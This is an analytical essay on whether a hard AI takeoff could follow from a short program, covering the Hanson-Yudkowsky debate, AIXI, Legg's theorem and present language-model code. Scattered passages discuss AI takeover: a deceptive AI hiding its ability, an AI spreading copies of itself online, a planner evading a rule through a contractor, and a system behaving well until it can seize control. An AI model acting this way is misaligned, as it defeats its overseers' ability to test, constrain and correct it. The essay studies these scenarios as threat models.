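# Hard takeoff versus gradual progress: whether a sudden jump in AI capability could follow from a small amount of code

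## What a hard takeoff is, and the argument from a small amount of code

A takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability, or somewhat less, to AI far more capable than any person. The AI is general, meaning it can learn and carry out almost any intellectual task, as a person can. In a hard takeoff, the passage takes days to months, too little time for anyone outside the project responsible to respond or compete. In a soft takeoff, it takes years, many developers take part, and the wider economy changes along the way. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this discussion, gives similar ranges of minutes to months for a hard takeoff and years or decades for a soft one. It also describes a hard takeoff as local. A hard takeoff is nicknamed "foom", after the sound of an explosion.

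One old argument for expecting a hard takeoff is that general intelligence may need only a small amount of code, so whoever finds the missing idea would leap ahead of everyone else. Their program would probably be dangerous, because a program free to take over the world may be shorter than one prevented from doing so. The opposing view is that capability comes from many small improvements, which spread between developers as they arrive.

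People discussing hard takeoff often conflate the claims that AI progress will be fast, that it will come in a jump, and that one project will get far ahead. Each can be true without the others.

### Speed, jumps and leads

If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three. That growth is very fast, but it has no jump in it, and someone who had charted the first year could have predicted the third. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that tries to separate fast growth from discontinuous growth, uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth, which would show up as a step in capability or in the rate at which capability changes. World economic output over the last 10,000 years counts as continuous by that standard. The Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia, but the whole record fits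 a single hyperbolic curve, on which growth speeds up as output rises.

A discontinuity is a single step much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Its size can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best programs gain 2 points a year on some test and a new design adds 30 points at once, the step is worth 15 years. If a quantity grows by doubling, the calculation uses doublings instead of points. An eightfold step is three doublings, which is one year of progress if the quantity had been doubling every four months, or six years if it had been doubling every two years. An improvement that is minor in a fast-moving field can therefore be a large discontinuity in a slow one.

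The answer also depends on what one measures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarizing a later round of the dispute, gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a third-tier journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. A chart of the right quantity would show no discontinuity, though people without that chart would still have lived through something that felt like one.

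Fast growth can turn a small lead into a large one without any jump, unless rivals copy the leader. If capability doubles every four months, a project one year ahead of its nearest rival is eight times as capable. If it doubles every 25 years, roughly the current doubling time for world output, a project one year ahead is only about 3 percent more capable.

It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others, as the economist Robin Hanson does. He is the best-known critic of the idea of a hard takeoff, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is its best-known advocate. In their exchanges, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson guessed that an economy with machine intelligence would double every week to month, but he rejected the idea that one AI would bring this about. In a conversation recorded by the grant-making organisation Open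 Philanthropy (2016), he still thought that massive rises in growth rates were possible in principle, but that a single superintelligent AI was very unlikely to cause them.

Early in the debate Hanson had listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", the degree to which quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. The lumpier the design, the wider the gap. Leaks of information narrow the gap, and he thought they were the main reason why farming and industry left less lopsided results than the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors. In Hanson's terms, the argument from a small amount of code is that the design of general AI is extremely lumpy.

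Brian Tomasik, a writer on the reduction of suffering who defends the soft view, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that the length of a takeoff matters less than whether a few developers or society at large will control the outcome. He adds that sole possession of a technology does not necessarily lead to conquest. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union with them. But an AI monopoly might be easier to keep, since AI should allow far more surveillance and control than anyone could manage in the 1940s.

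The boundary in time is also imprecise. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. He expected a much faster takeoff, though, because he thought a gradual one would require a coincidence. A processor running at 2 gigahertz completes about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. If the number of steps a takeoff needs could lie anywhere on an enormously wide scale, it would be unlikely to fall in the narrow band that people experience as gradual. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from the same debate, pointed out that people will do all the early work on the AI at human pace, and that even afterwards it will rely on them for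 parts. That seems a fair objection, at least for the early part of the takeoff, because the process starts at a pace people experience as gradual.

### Code, weights, compute and effort

"A small amount of code" refers to the program that people write, and excludes what the system later learns from data. A neural network stores most of what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A program of 5,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, fills 200 kilobytes. A network of 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, a million times as much. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* suspected in 2008 that the code of a working AI would be small and already well optimised by its programmers, while the mind itself would be a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. If so, an AI that rewrote its own code would gain only a limited amount.

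Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a system, and a short program can require any amount of it. Tomasik's example is AIXI(tl), Marcus Hutter's design for a theoretically optimal general intelligence. Tomasik writes that most AI researchers feel it will not work in practice because it requires an astronomical amount of compute.

A program's length also has no fixed relation to the research effort needed to discover it. Ten lines may take decades of failed attempts, and a company can write a million lines of payroll software without one new idea.

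The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), tied effort to results with a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "recalcitrance" to mean how hard it is to make a system more intelligent by a given amount. If 100 researchers are at work and each additional point of ability takes 50 researcher-years, the system gains 2 points a year. If an insight reduces that to 5 researcher-years, the system gains 20 points a year. Hiring 900 more researchers without the insight would also raise the gain to 20 points a year.

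The relation is close to a definition, and it can't be used to predict anything until its terms have values. In the argument from a small amount of code, the denominator, recalcitrance, becomes very low somewhere beyond one missing idea. But a fall in recalcitrance changes the rate of progress, not the level of ability already reached. For ability to leap from below human to far above it in roughly a single step, recalcitrance has to stay close to zero across that entire range.

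### The argument in four premises

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. General intelligence needs little code.
2. A system able to take over the world needs less code than an equally able one prevented from doing so.
3. Little code means few insights.
4. Few insights mean a sudden jump in capability.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 together imply the jump. One project gains a lead if its rivals lack the last insight and cannot copy it in time. Premise 2 concerns which kind of system arrives first, and it supports a conclusion about that only if developers find shorter programs before longer ones, which the argument does not state. If only premise 2 is false, the jump still comes, but it may just as well produce a constrained system, meaning a general system built so that it does not, or cannot, seize control. If only premise 4 is false, unconstrained systems may still come first, but they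 would arrive gradually, and perhaps among rivals of similar strength.

This four-step version is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky held views close to premises 1 and 3. He wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn many things rather than know them, that it is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. His example of the wrong approach was Cyc, a project that stored knowledge as a huge number of sentences for a machine to use. Hanson, who admired Cyc, answered that evolution's clumsiness suggests better architectures exist, but shows nothing about how much architecture contributes to a mind relative to content, or how easily anyone will find many powerful improvements.

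The two positions are less opposed on premise 1 than they look. Someone can believe that capability comes mostly from content and that the code is still short, provided the system learns its content from data. But this makes premise 4 harder to defend, because data and compute then help to set the pace, and they may not arrive all at once.

Hanson states premises 3 and 4 when describing a scenario he doubts. In his account, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software architecture, applies it, and then advances quickly together with its AI.

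Premise 2 has no such source, and it would be unfair to attribute it to either man. Yudkowsky did think that safety takes something extra. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes design features that a benevolent AI requires, and in the debate he expected that researchers with shallow insights would build an unfriendly AI by default, whereas a friendly one would take deep insight. Those claims concern understanding and goals. He also remarked that, given a hard takeoff and an AI with correctly specified goals, finding a way to avoid taking over the world would itself require some effort. That remark was about what a builder should do with unlimited power and did not address the length of the program.

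A jump could also come from recursive self-improvement, which does not depend on short code. In this process, AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. In Bostrom's relation, this raises the effort applied, regardless of what happens to recalcitrance. Yudkowsky gave this route the most weight in *Hard Takeoff*, alongside others such as a sudden windfall of computing power, or a last component that makes the rest of a mind far more useful, as may have happened somewhere between chimpanzees and humans. He regarded his reasons as partly independent, so one of them might be enough. Because self-improvement does not rely on the four premises, refuting them would not weaken the case for it, and evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not support them.

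### Where the dispute comes from

The debate took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson opened with an imaginary company that improves its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries, and asked why anyone should believe such a plan. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how directly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability, and that this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

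Hanson also estimated the growth he was being asked to believe in. He guessed that an AI's capability must grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, for it to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Over a week, that is about one doubling every three hours. Yudkowsky said this misdescribed his view. He had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude up to the invention of nanotechnology, and further growth after that. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two argued again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

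Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that same year and brought the hard-takeoff view to a much wider audience. In his scenario, the rate of progress changes abruptly twice, once when AI reaches the human baseline and once at the "crossover", when AI does most of the work of improving itself.

Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's picture until early 2014, when a friend pointed out how severely computing power limits human-level minds. He then came to expect a soft takeoff. He wrote that almost all AI innovations had come in tiny steps, and that in his experience the learning algorithm mattered less than the data, which ties performance to hardware that generally grows steadily. J. Storrs Hall made one of the objections he found more convincing, that an AI improving itself into a world power would have to outpace the entire world economy, and would do better to specialise and sell its services.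 Tomasik did not rule out a hard takeoff, but he noted that an AI could take over without one. Even a human-level AI might gain control of human infrastructure if it spread copies of itself over the internet.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side with an essay in 2018 and debated it with Yudkowsky in 2021. As a test of his view, he predicted that world output would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling began. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. He reasoned that whenever people can build something impressive, they could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been valuable. Yudkowsky disputed the test because regulation can keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI can hide its ability, so output might barely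 change before a takeoff. He also disputed the reasoning, arguing that no slightly worse nuclear bomb came before the first one. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the position closest to the argument from a small amount of code. He argued that intelligence has a simple core, meaning that one compact, still undiscovered learning method accounts for most of general intelligence.

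## How short a program for general intelligence could be

Whether general intelligence needs only a little code is partly a mathematical question, because mathematicians have a standard measure of how short a program can be. The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, since a one-line loop will print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. The measure also applies to behaviours, so the description length of perfect noughts and crosses is the length of the shortest program that plays it.

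Description length depends on the machine that runs the program, but only up to a constant, because any universal machine (one able to run every program) can imitate any other using a program of fixed length (Legg, 2006, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*). In practice that constant can be large, and one line of Python may set off thousands of lines inside the Python interpreter. Description length is therefore useful for distinguishing a program of kilobytes from one of gigabytes, but the difference between 200 lines and 2,000 doesn't mean much.

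### AIXI

The best-known short definition of general intelligence is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. At the start, it knows only that some program generates the environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) defines its choice of action in a single formula, which amounts to the following steps.

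1. Consider every possible program that could be the environment.
2. Discard those that would have produced different observations or rewards from the ones received so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits.
4. For every plan the agent could follow, work out the total future reward it would earn in each remaining program, multiply by that program's weight, and add up the results.
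5. Take the first action of the plan with the highest sum.

In symbols, the agent picks the plan p that maximises

Σ 2^(−length of q) × V(p, q)

where the sum runs over every program q that fits the history, and V(p, q) is the reward that p would collect in q up to some horizon.

The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's earlier paper on the model, gives an intuition for them. If someone chose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, a particular 10-bit program would come up once in 2^10 attempts and a particular 13-bit program once in 2^13, so the shorter one is eight times as likely.

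Suppose those two programs are the only ones left. Plan A would earn 3 units of reward in the shorter program and none in the longer, so its score is 8 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 24. Plan B would earn 2 in the shorter and 20 in the longer, so its score is 8 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 36. AIXI follows plan B. It assigns the shorter program a much higher probability of being the true one, but plan B's larger reward in the longer program outweighs that.

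The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. People often cite them to argue that a general-purpose algorithm can't exist. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) answers that the theorems do not apply to learners such as AIXI, which favour structured problems instead of treating all problems as equally likely. Whether our world is structured in this way is an empirical question, though it would be hard to do science in a world that wasn't.

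A definition of general intelligence can fit on one line, but no computer can run it. Step 2 requires knowing what every program would output, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. An algorithm can get closer to AIXI's choice by running more programs for longer, but Hutter points out that the approximation converges extremely slowly and that nobody could ever be sure it had reached the right answer.

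### The computable version and its cost

To get something a computer could run in principle, Hutter limited the programs considered to l bits in length and t steps of running time per cycle. The result, AIXItl, chooses among possible agents instead of weighing environments directly.

In a one-time set-up, AIXItl generates every string up to a certain length and checks whether it is a valid mathematical proof that some agent program never overestimates the reward it will get. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits. In each cycle after that, it runs all of these programs for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and the amount of reward it can guarantee, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest guarantee. The proofs prevent a bad program from being selected by overestimating its reward.

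Hutter proved that, by a measure based on those guarantees, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the two limits that has a short enough proof. The code is very short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits, so raising l from 1,000 bits to 64,000 adds only a few bits to the program.

The program is short, but its running time is enormous. Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, because there are about 2^l programs of up to l bits to run, each for up to t steps. For l = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, there are about 10^301 programs, while the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. For l = 64,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, the number of programs has more than 19,000 digits. Checking the proofs at the start takes even longer. The guarantee also has a gap, because a program that acts well but lacks a proof that it does will lose to a worse program that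 has one.

So if compute is unlimited, premise 1 is true and almost trivial. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom Tomasik quotes, took this to mean that coping with limited time and memory is a critical part of intelligence, and that general AI would be an easy problem without those limits. This seems right. Many tasks have a short program that is hopelessly slow and a longer one that is fast. Hutter gives the example of breaking RSA encryption. A program needs only a few lines to find the two prime factors of the public key and decrypt the message, but for keys of the usual size, no ordinary computer could find the factors in any useful time.

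Hutter disagreed in theory with the many researchers who believe that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas. In practice, he agreed with them to the extent that a builder should supply special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them, to save computing time. AIXI and AIXItl don't show whether a short program can reach general intelligence on hardware people can build, which is the version of premise 1 that matters for a takeoff.

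### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, then a researcher at the same Swiss institute as Hutter and later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, asked whether some elegant program that a computer can run might be nearly as general as AIXI. He studied prediction, which any agent needs to choose its actions, and gave a short proof that no such program exists.

Take any predictor, meaning a program that reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. Write a second program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The resulting sequence defeats the predictor at every step. Yet the program that produces it is only slightly longer than the predictor, by a fixed amount. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself. It follows that

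if a predictor can learn every sequence of description length up to n, its own description length is at least about n.

"Learn" here means that after some point the predictor makes no more mistakes. The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited data and computing time. Legg noted that the theorem extends to agents that learn from reward. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) likewise concluded that no implementable algorithm can learn all computable data.

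Legg proved in the same paper that a learner can be simpler than what it learns. A few lines of code that look for repetition will learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a billion random bits long. The theorem requires the predictor to start with information that it could not get by watching the sequence.

There is good reason to doubt that Legg's theorem limits AI in our world, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are almost impossibly slow to compute. Legg showed that one short program can learn every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to generate, once n is large enough. As far as anyone knows, ordinary physical processes fall well within that limit. After seeing n bits, the program runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first one whose output matches the sequence so far.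 But this takes up to about 2^202 steps, or 6 × 10^60, after only 100 bits, so the short predictor needs far too much computation to be useful, as does AIXItl.

If a predictor is fast enough to be practical, the sequence that defeats it is also fast to compute, so such a sequence can't be ruled out as too slow to generate. But to produce it, something in the environment would have to run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of each prediction. An opponent in a game of bluff might do this if it could simulate the player well enough, but weather and proteins don't, and neither does most of what an AI would have to learn about.

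Computer scientists are used to this gap between the worst case and the usual case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses a different family of theorems, about how long hard problems take to solve, and gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The problem is intractable in the worst case, but people have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Someone who will accept a nearly perfect answer on the cases that come up in practice can often ignore the theorem, and the same may well be true of prediction.

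A "complex" predictor can still be a small program. Legg proved that a predictor barely longer than n bits is enough to learn everything up to complexity n. A program of 200 kilobytes, the size of 5,000 lines of code, could in principle learn every sequence with a description of up to about 1.6 million bits. Finding that program would be difficult, because his construction relies on a built-in number that no general method can calculate. He also proved that past some value of n, probably around 1,000, mathematicians can never prove that a given predictor can learn everything up to complexity n, even if it can. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. These results don't refute premise 1, but they make it less likely that someone will derive a short and powerful program from pure theory.

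### What the genome allows

Whatever people inherit through their DNA that enables them to learn language, physics and accountancy has to fit in the human genome, which holds about 775 megabytes. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits. Only part of this concerns the brain, because the genome also contains the instructions for the rest of the body. Much of the genome is also repetitive, so a compressed copy would be smaller.

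An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. At one byte each, a list of them would fill 100 terabytes, roughly 130,000 times the size of the genome. DNA can therefore hold rules for growing and adjusting connections, but not the full list.

However, the bound is weak evidence for a short program. At 40 characters a line, 775 megabytes is about 19 million lines of code. If only a tenth of the genome specified the brain, that would still be nearly 2 million lines, far more than a small team could discover in a single insight. The 775 megabytes also leave out the cell machinery that reads the genome, much as the size of a Python file leaves out the interpreter. This omission is probably minor, because yeast cells have most of the same basic machinery and little if any intelligence.

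Showing that the program is short, and not just under 775 megabytes, requires an argument about how the brain works. Byrnes offers one in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he argues for a simple core of intelligence. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers that have their own types of neuron and patterns of connection. If the units are alike, the genome only needs to encode one of them and an instruction to repeat it.

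His other evidence is what people have done with this one design. Without any change to it, they invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Someone operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better within hours, without needing a new kind of brain. Evolution also had little time to change the design after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, about 6 or 7 million years ago. The two species' genomes differ little, which leaves little room for a large set of new, specialised abilities.

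Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories disagree about what the layers do, and the simulations built on them are toy models. He takes this as a sign that important ideas remain undiscovered. But it also means that no one has checked whether the algorithm is short, and even a repeating unit could be very complicated.

### Specialised structures and innate abilities

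Critics can point out that the cortex is not the whole brain. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of events, even if their cortex is healthy. Older structures deep in the brain produce hunger, fear and interest in other people, and so help determine what the cortex learns about. Areas of the cortex also differ in the thickness of their layers and in which other parts they connect to, and those differences appear in much the same places in everyone. A program that has to specify a dozen special-purpose parts and their connections is longer than one that repeats a single part.

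Byrnes replies by falling back on the whole brain, whose design still has to fit in the genome. That position is safe, but it gives up most of the argument's appeal, because it guarantees only the 775-megabyte limit again. A better reply is that the cortex is more flexible than its regular map suggests. In people blind from an early age, areas that normally handle vision help read Braille by touch. The wiring seems to determine which data an area receives more than what it can do with them. If so, the special parts may lengthen the program modestly without replacing its core.

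The argument from innate abilities is that some of the content is there at birth. A foal stands within an hour or two, and a spider can build a web without ever having seen one. Hutter recognised the same problem for robots. A robot that starts with no knowledge and learns only from reward may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and then it has no chance to learn from the mistake. It needs some built-in abilities to survive, and he conceded that these "may not be that rudimentary at all". In his more general version, an agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven or to hell, and nothing in its experience indicates which action leads where. Without prior knowledge, no learner, however good, can do well in both possible worlds.

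This objection is strongest for animals, weaker for people, and weakest for AI. Hutter observed that simpler animals depend on reflexes, while humans have years of protected childhood, which suggests that learning can replace much of the built-in content. An AI in a data centre doesn't need to find food or avoid falling, and its builders can restore it from a copy after an error and give it their knowledge as text. Hutter remarked that AIXI has no sharp boundary between programming and training, because a builder could present special-purpose methods as the first thing the agent reads. He thought it would be cheating to do this and then claim that the agent had no such methods. The amount of content is the same whether it is counted as code or as training data.

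Hutter raised a deeper worry about evolution. A short string of bits can hold information that would take an enormous amount of computation to find. For example, the first n binary digits of a number known as Ω contain, in compressed form, the answers to about 2^n problems that no general method can solve. Evolution ran for billions of years on an immense number of organisms, and it might have stored something comparably valuable in our genes. In that case the program for intelligence would be short enough to fit in a genome, but no one could work it out from first principles. Hutter offered this only as a possibility, but it seems likely that a few megabytes of DNA at least hold the results of a great many experiments that nobody has repeated.

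### Culture as a second store

Most of what makes a modern person capable is not in the genome. Each generation passes on languages, numerals, crop varieties, calculus and the habit of testing claims by experiment through teaching. Like genes, these accumulated through variation and selection, as people copied what worked and dropped what didn't. No one raised without them would reinvent more than a small fraction in a lifetime. A full count of the information behind human ability would therefore add what libraries, schools and workshops hold to the genome's 775 megabytes.

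People with roughly our anatomy have existed for about 300,000 years, and farming for about 12,000. For some 96 percent of that time, they hunted, gathered, and made stone tools and art, and they built rockets only much later. If the genome contained a short program for general intelligence all along, it did not lead to a rapid leap.

Human brains created culture, so culture shows what the brain's design can do given time and isn't a separate source of intelligence. But creating it took billions of people, most of whom contributed nothing new. Culture also explains part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A small genetic change may have made our ancestors just good enough at copying one another for knowledge to accumulate, and that knowledge would then account for most of the gap. If so, we can infer little from the small genetic distance about how much better the underlying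 learning algorithm became.

A stronger answer is that an AI would not have to wait for culture to develop, because it can start with most of what humanity has written down. The first people with modern brains had nothing to read, and that lack of accumulated culture may have held them back by a quarter of a million years. Having it from the start could speed up an AI's progress. This helps the case for a fast takeoff, but it means that some of the speed would come from existing text rather than from the program. Every competing developer has access to much the same text, and present systems have already been trained on it.

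### Code and weights in present systems

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a program that uses only Python's standard library to train a small language model and generate text with it. In *microgpt*, he gives its length as 200 lines and writes that it contains the complete algorithm: "Everything else is just efficiency." Analytics Vidhya's *How Andrej Karpathy Built a Working Transformer in 243 Lines of Code* (2026) gives a higher count, presumably from an earlier version. The code Karpathy posted has 175 non-blank lines, several of which are comments.

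The program reads a list of names and learns to make up new ones. It turns each letter into a number, feeds the numbers through a network that follows the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 with minor changes, and compares the predicted next letter with the real one. It works out how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this 1,000 times. With 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name, the network has 4,192 weights. At two bytes each, they would fill about 8 kilobytes, roughly the size of the code.

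That balance disappears as the network grows. The network's depth and width are each a single number in the file. Changing the depth from 1 layer to 100 and the width from 16 to about 29,000 makes the code only a few characters longer, but the network it describes then has a trillion weights. Those weights fill two terabytes, about 250 million times the size of the code.

| What is measured | Approximate size |
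|---|---|
| microgpt's code, at 40 characters a line | 8 kilobytes |
| microgpt's 4,192 weights, at two bytes each | 8 kilobytes |
| The code of nanochat, at 40 characters a line | 320 kilobytes |
| The human genome, at 2 bits a base pair | 775 megabytes |
| A trillion weights, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes |
| 100 trillion brain connections, at one byte each | 100 terabytes |

Karpathy's file handles one number at a time, so nobody could train the larger network with it. In a comment under the code, one user reported that a version using a standard numerical library ran about 250 times as fast, even at the original tiny size. Another of Karpathy's projects, nanochat, is closer to a real product. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes it as a full ChatGPT-style system, with training, text generation and a web page for talking to the model. It has around 8,000 lines, most of them in Python.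 Training a model that can hold a conversation takes four hours on eight rented graphics chips and costs about $100. But nanochat also relies on PyTorch, a far longer library, so much more code runs than the 8,000 lines Karpathy had to write.

Production systems need much more code. Developers write code to collect and filter trillions of words of text, to split the arithmetic across thousands of chips and recover when some fail, and to serve millions of users at once. After the main training, they train the model further on examples of good answers and then by rewarding it for success at tasks, which they also have to build. A little of this code changes what the model learns, but most of it makes the learning affordable. Karpathy's "just efficiency" and Goertzel's remark about limited resources both describe this code, with opposite emphasis. Developers can't build a capable language model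 without efficiency, even though the definition of a language model can leave it out.

The code for present systems is small, but its length doesn't indicate what a model will be able to do or when. Essentially the same code that trains a model to invent names can, with more data, more chips and larger settings, train one able to discuss law or write software. The basic design was public by 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and models built on it improved over the following years with the help of more data, more compute and better training methods. The information in those models came from text that a great many people wrote.

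Byrnes would not accept language models as the test, because he thinks they lack the simple core and make up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. The amount of data they need gives this view some support. A well-read adult has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while developers train large models on trillions. The brain's learning method may get far more out of each word, the genome may supply a head start, or sight, touch and movement may provide the rest of the data. These explanations could all be true, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

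If it is mostly the learning method, premise 1 becomes interesting again, because a short program would not need a trillion words, and Byrnes expects it would not need much computing power either. Its discoverer would have something that rivals could not match just by spending more. This is a much stronger claim than saying the code is short, and the example of the brain doesn't establish it. The genome could hold a learning method of 2,000 lines or one of 2 million.

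## Whether preventing a takeover requires more code

According to premise 2, a system able to take over the world needs less code than an equally able one prevented from doing so. Part of this is true by definition. The constrained programs at any level of competence are a subset of all programs at that level, so the shortest constrained program must be at least as long as the shortest program overall.

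There is also an upper limit. Take the shortest program overall and attach a working constraint, meaning a piece of code that stops any takeover and leaves the system at the same level of competence. The result is a constrained program. If L is the length of the shortest program overall, then

L ≤ length of the shortest constrained program ≤ L + length of the shortest working constraint

give or take the few characters that join the two pieces. With L at 200 kilobytes and a working constraint of 2 kilobytes, the constrained program is at most 1 percent longer.

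The same reasoning applies to any property. The shortest program that is always polite can't be shorter than the shortest program overall, and neither can the shortest program that does take over the world. The two lengths in the inequality are equal if the shortest program is already harmless, because the working constraint then has length zero. Premise 2 is true only if the shortest program would seize control, and showing this requires an argument about how short general programs behave. The upper limit also assumes that a working constraint exists. Above some level of competence there may be none, and the comparison in premise 2 could not be made.

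### What "equally able" means

In 1982 David Horne wrote a 672-byte chess program for the Sinclair ZX81, a home computer. It left out a few rules, such as castling, but it could play a game. It is shorter than any plausible program for general intelligence, and it is harmless because it can only choose chess moves. So premise 2 would be false if it compared dangerous programs with safe ones of any ability.

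The comparison therefore has to hold competence fixed, which means choosing which tasks to test. If the test includes seizing control of a country on request, no constrained system can pass it. A sensible test would cover ordinary work such as programming, research and running a business. Even this work uses some of the skills needed for a takeover, since running a business requires raising money, hiring people and negotiating.

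A builder can also constrain a system by leaving code out. If printed advice is enough for the job, a program that only prints text on a screen can do it with slightly less code than one that can also send emails and move money. It is less clear that this restriction would prevent a takeover, because people may do what the text advises.

### A planner with a permission rule

Suppose a delivery company has a planner that predicts the result of every available action and scores it by expected profit. Its central line is

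choose the action with the highest score

and the constrained version is

choose the action with the highest score among those permitted

This adds only a few words, but someone also has to write the permission rule. Suppose the planner is choosing among four actions, and the company doesn't want it to acquire large amounts of computing power.

| Action | Score | Allowed by "do not rent servers" | Allowed by "do not gain control of more computing power" |
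|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the lorries | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Add a night shift | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| Rent 10,000 servers to forecast demand | 90 | No | No |
| Pay a contractor to rent the servers | 89 | Yes | No |

Without the rule "do not rent servers", the planner rents the servers. With it, the planner pays the contractor and ends up with the same 10,000 machines. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a rule removes the best plan but not the reason that plan scored well, the planner often chooses a close variant.

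The other rule works in this example, and the planner adds a night shift. The rule takes about 50 characters in English, or 400 bits at 8 bits a character. But a computer can't apply it until someone defines "control". For example, someone has to decide whether the planner controls a server that a contractor operates on its advice, or a manager who has approved its last 500 recommendations. If a programmer has to answer such questions in code, starting from scratch, the definition could easily be longer than the planner's own code.

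The constraint also lowers the score from 90 to 75. To match the unconstrained planner, the constrained one would have to find a permitted action worth 90, which might take a better model of the business or a longer search. If no such action exists, no planner can follow the rule and still score 90, however short the rule is.

### Whether the shortest program comes first

Premise 2 matters for a takeoff only if people tend to find shorter programs before longer ones. Suppose programs were found by tossing coins, as in the search behind AIXI's weights. Each extra bit would then halve the chance of producing a given program, so a hundred extra bits, or about 12 characters of text, would make it 2^100 (about 10^30) times less likely. The 400-bit rule would make the constrained planner about 10^120 times less likely than the free one, so the free planner would almost certainly come first.

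No one could find either planner by random guessing, because a 200-kilobyte program has 1.6 million bits and would turn up once in 2^1,600,000 attempts. Whoever finds it will have used a method whose odds don't halve with each extra bit, such as theory, experiment or copying. After that, an engineer can type 50 more characters in less than a minute. AIXI's weights represent the agent's beliefs about its environment and don't describe how programmers work.

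Engineers mostly start with a program that works and change it until customers will pay for it, which usually makes it longer. Customers also want some constraints, because a planner that forecasts demand well but empties the company's bank account is useless to them. But they can only reject faults they notice, and a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to seize control would pass their tests.

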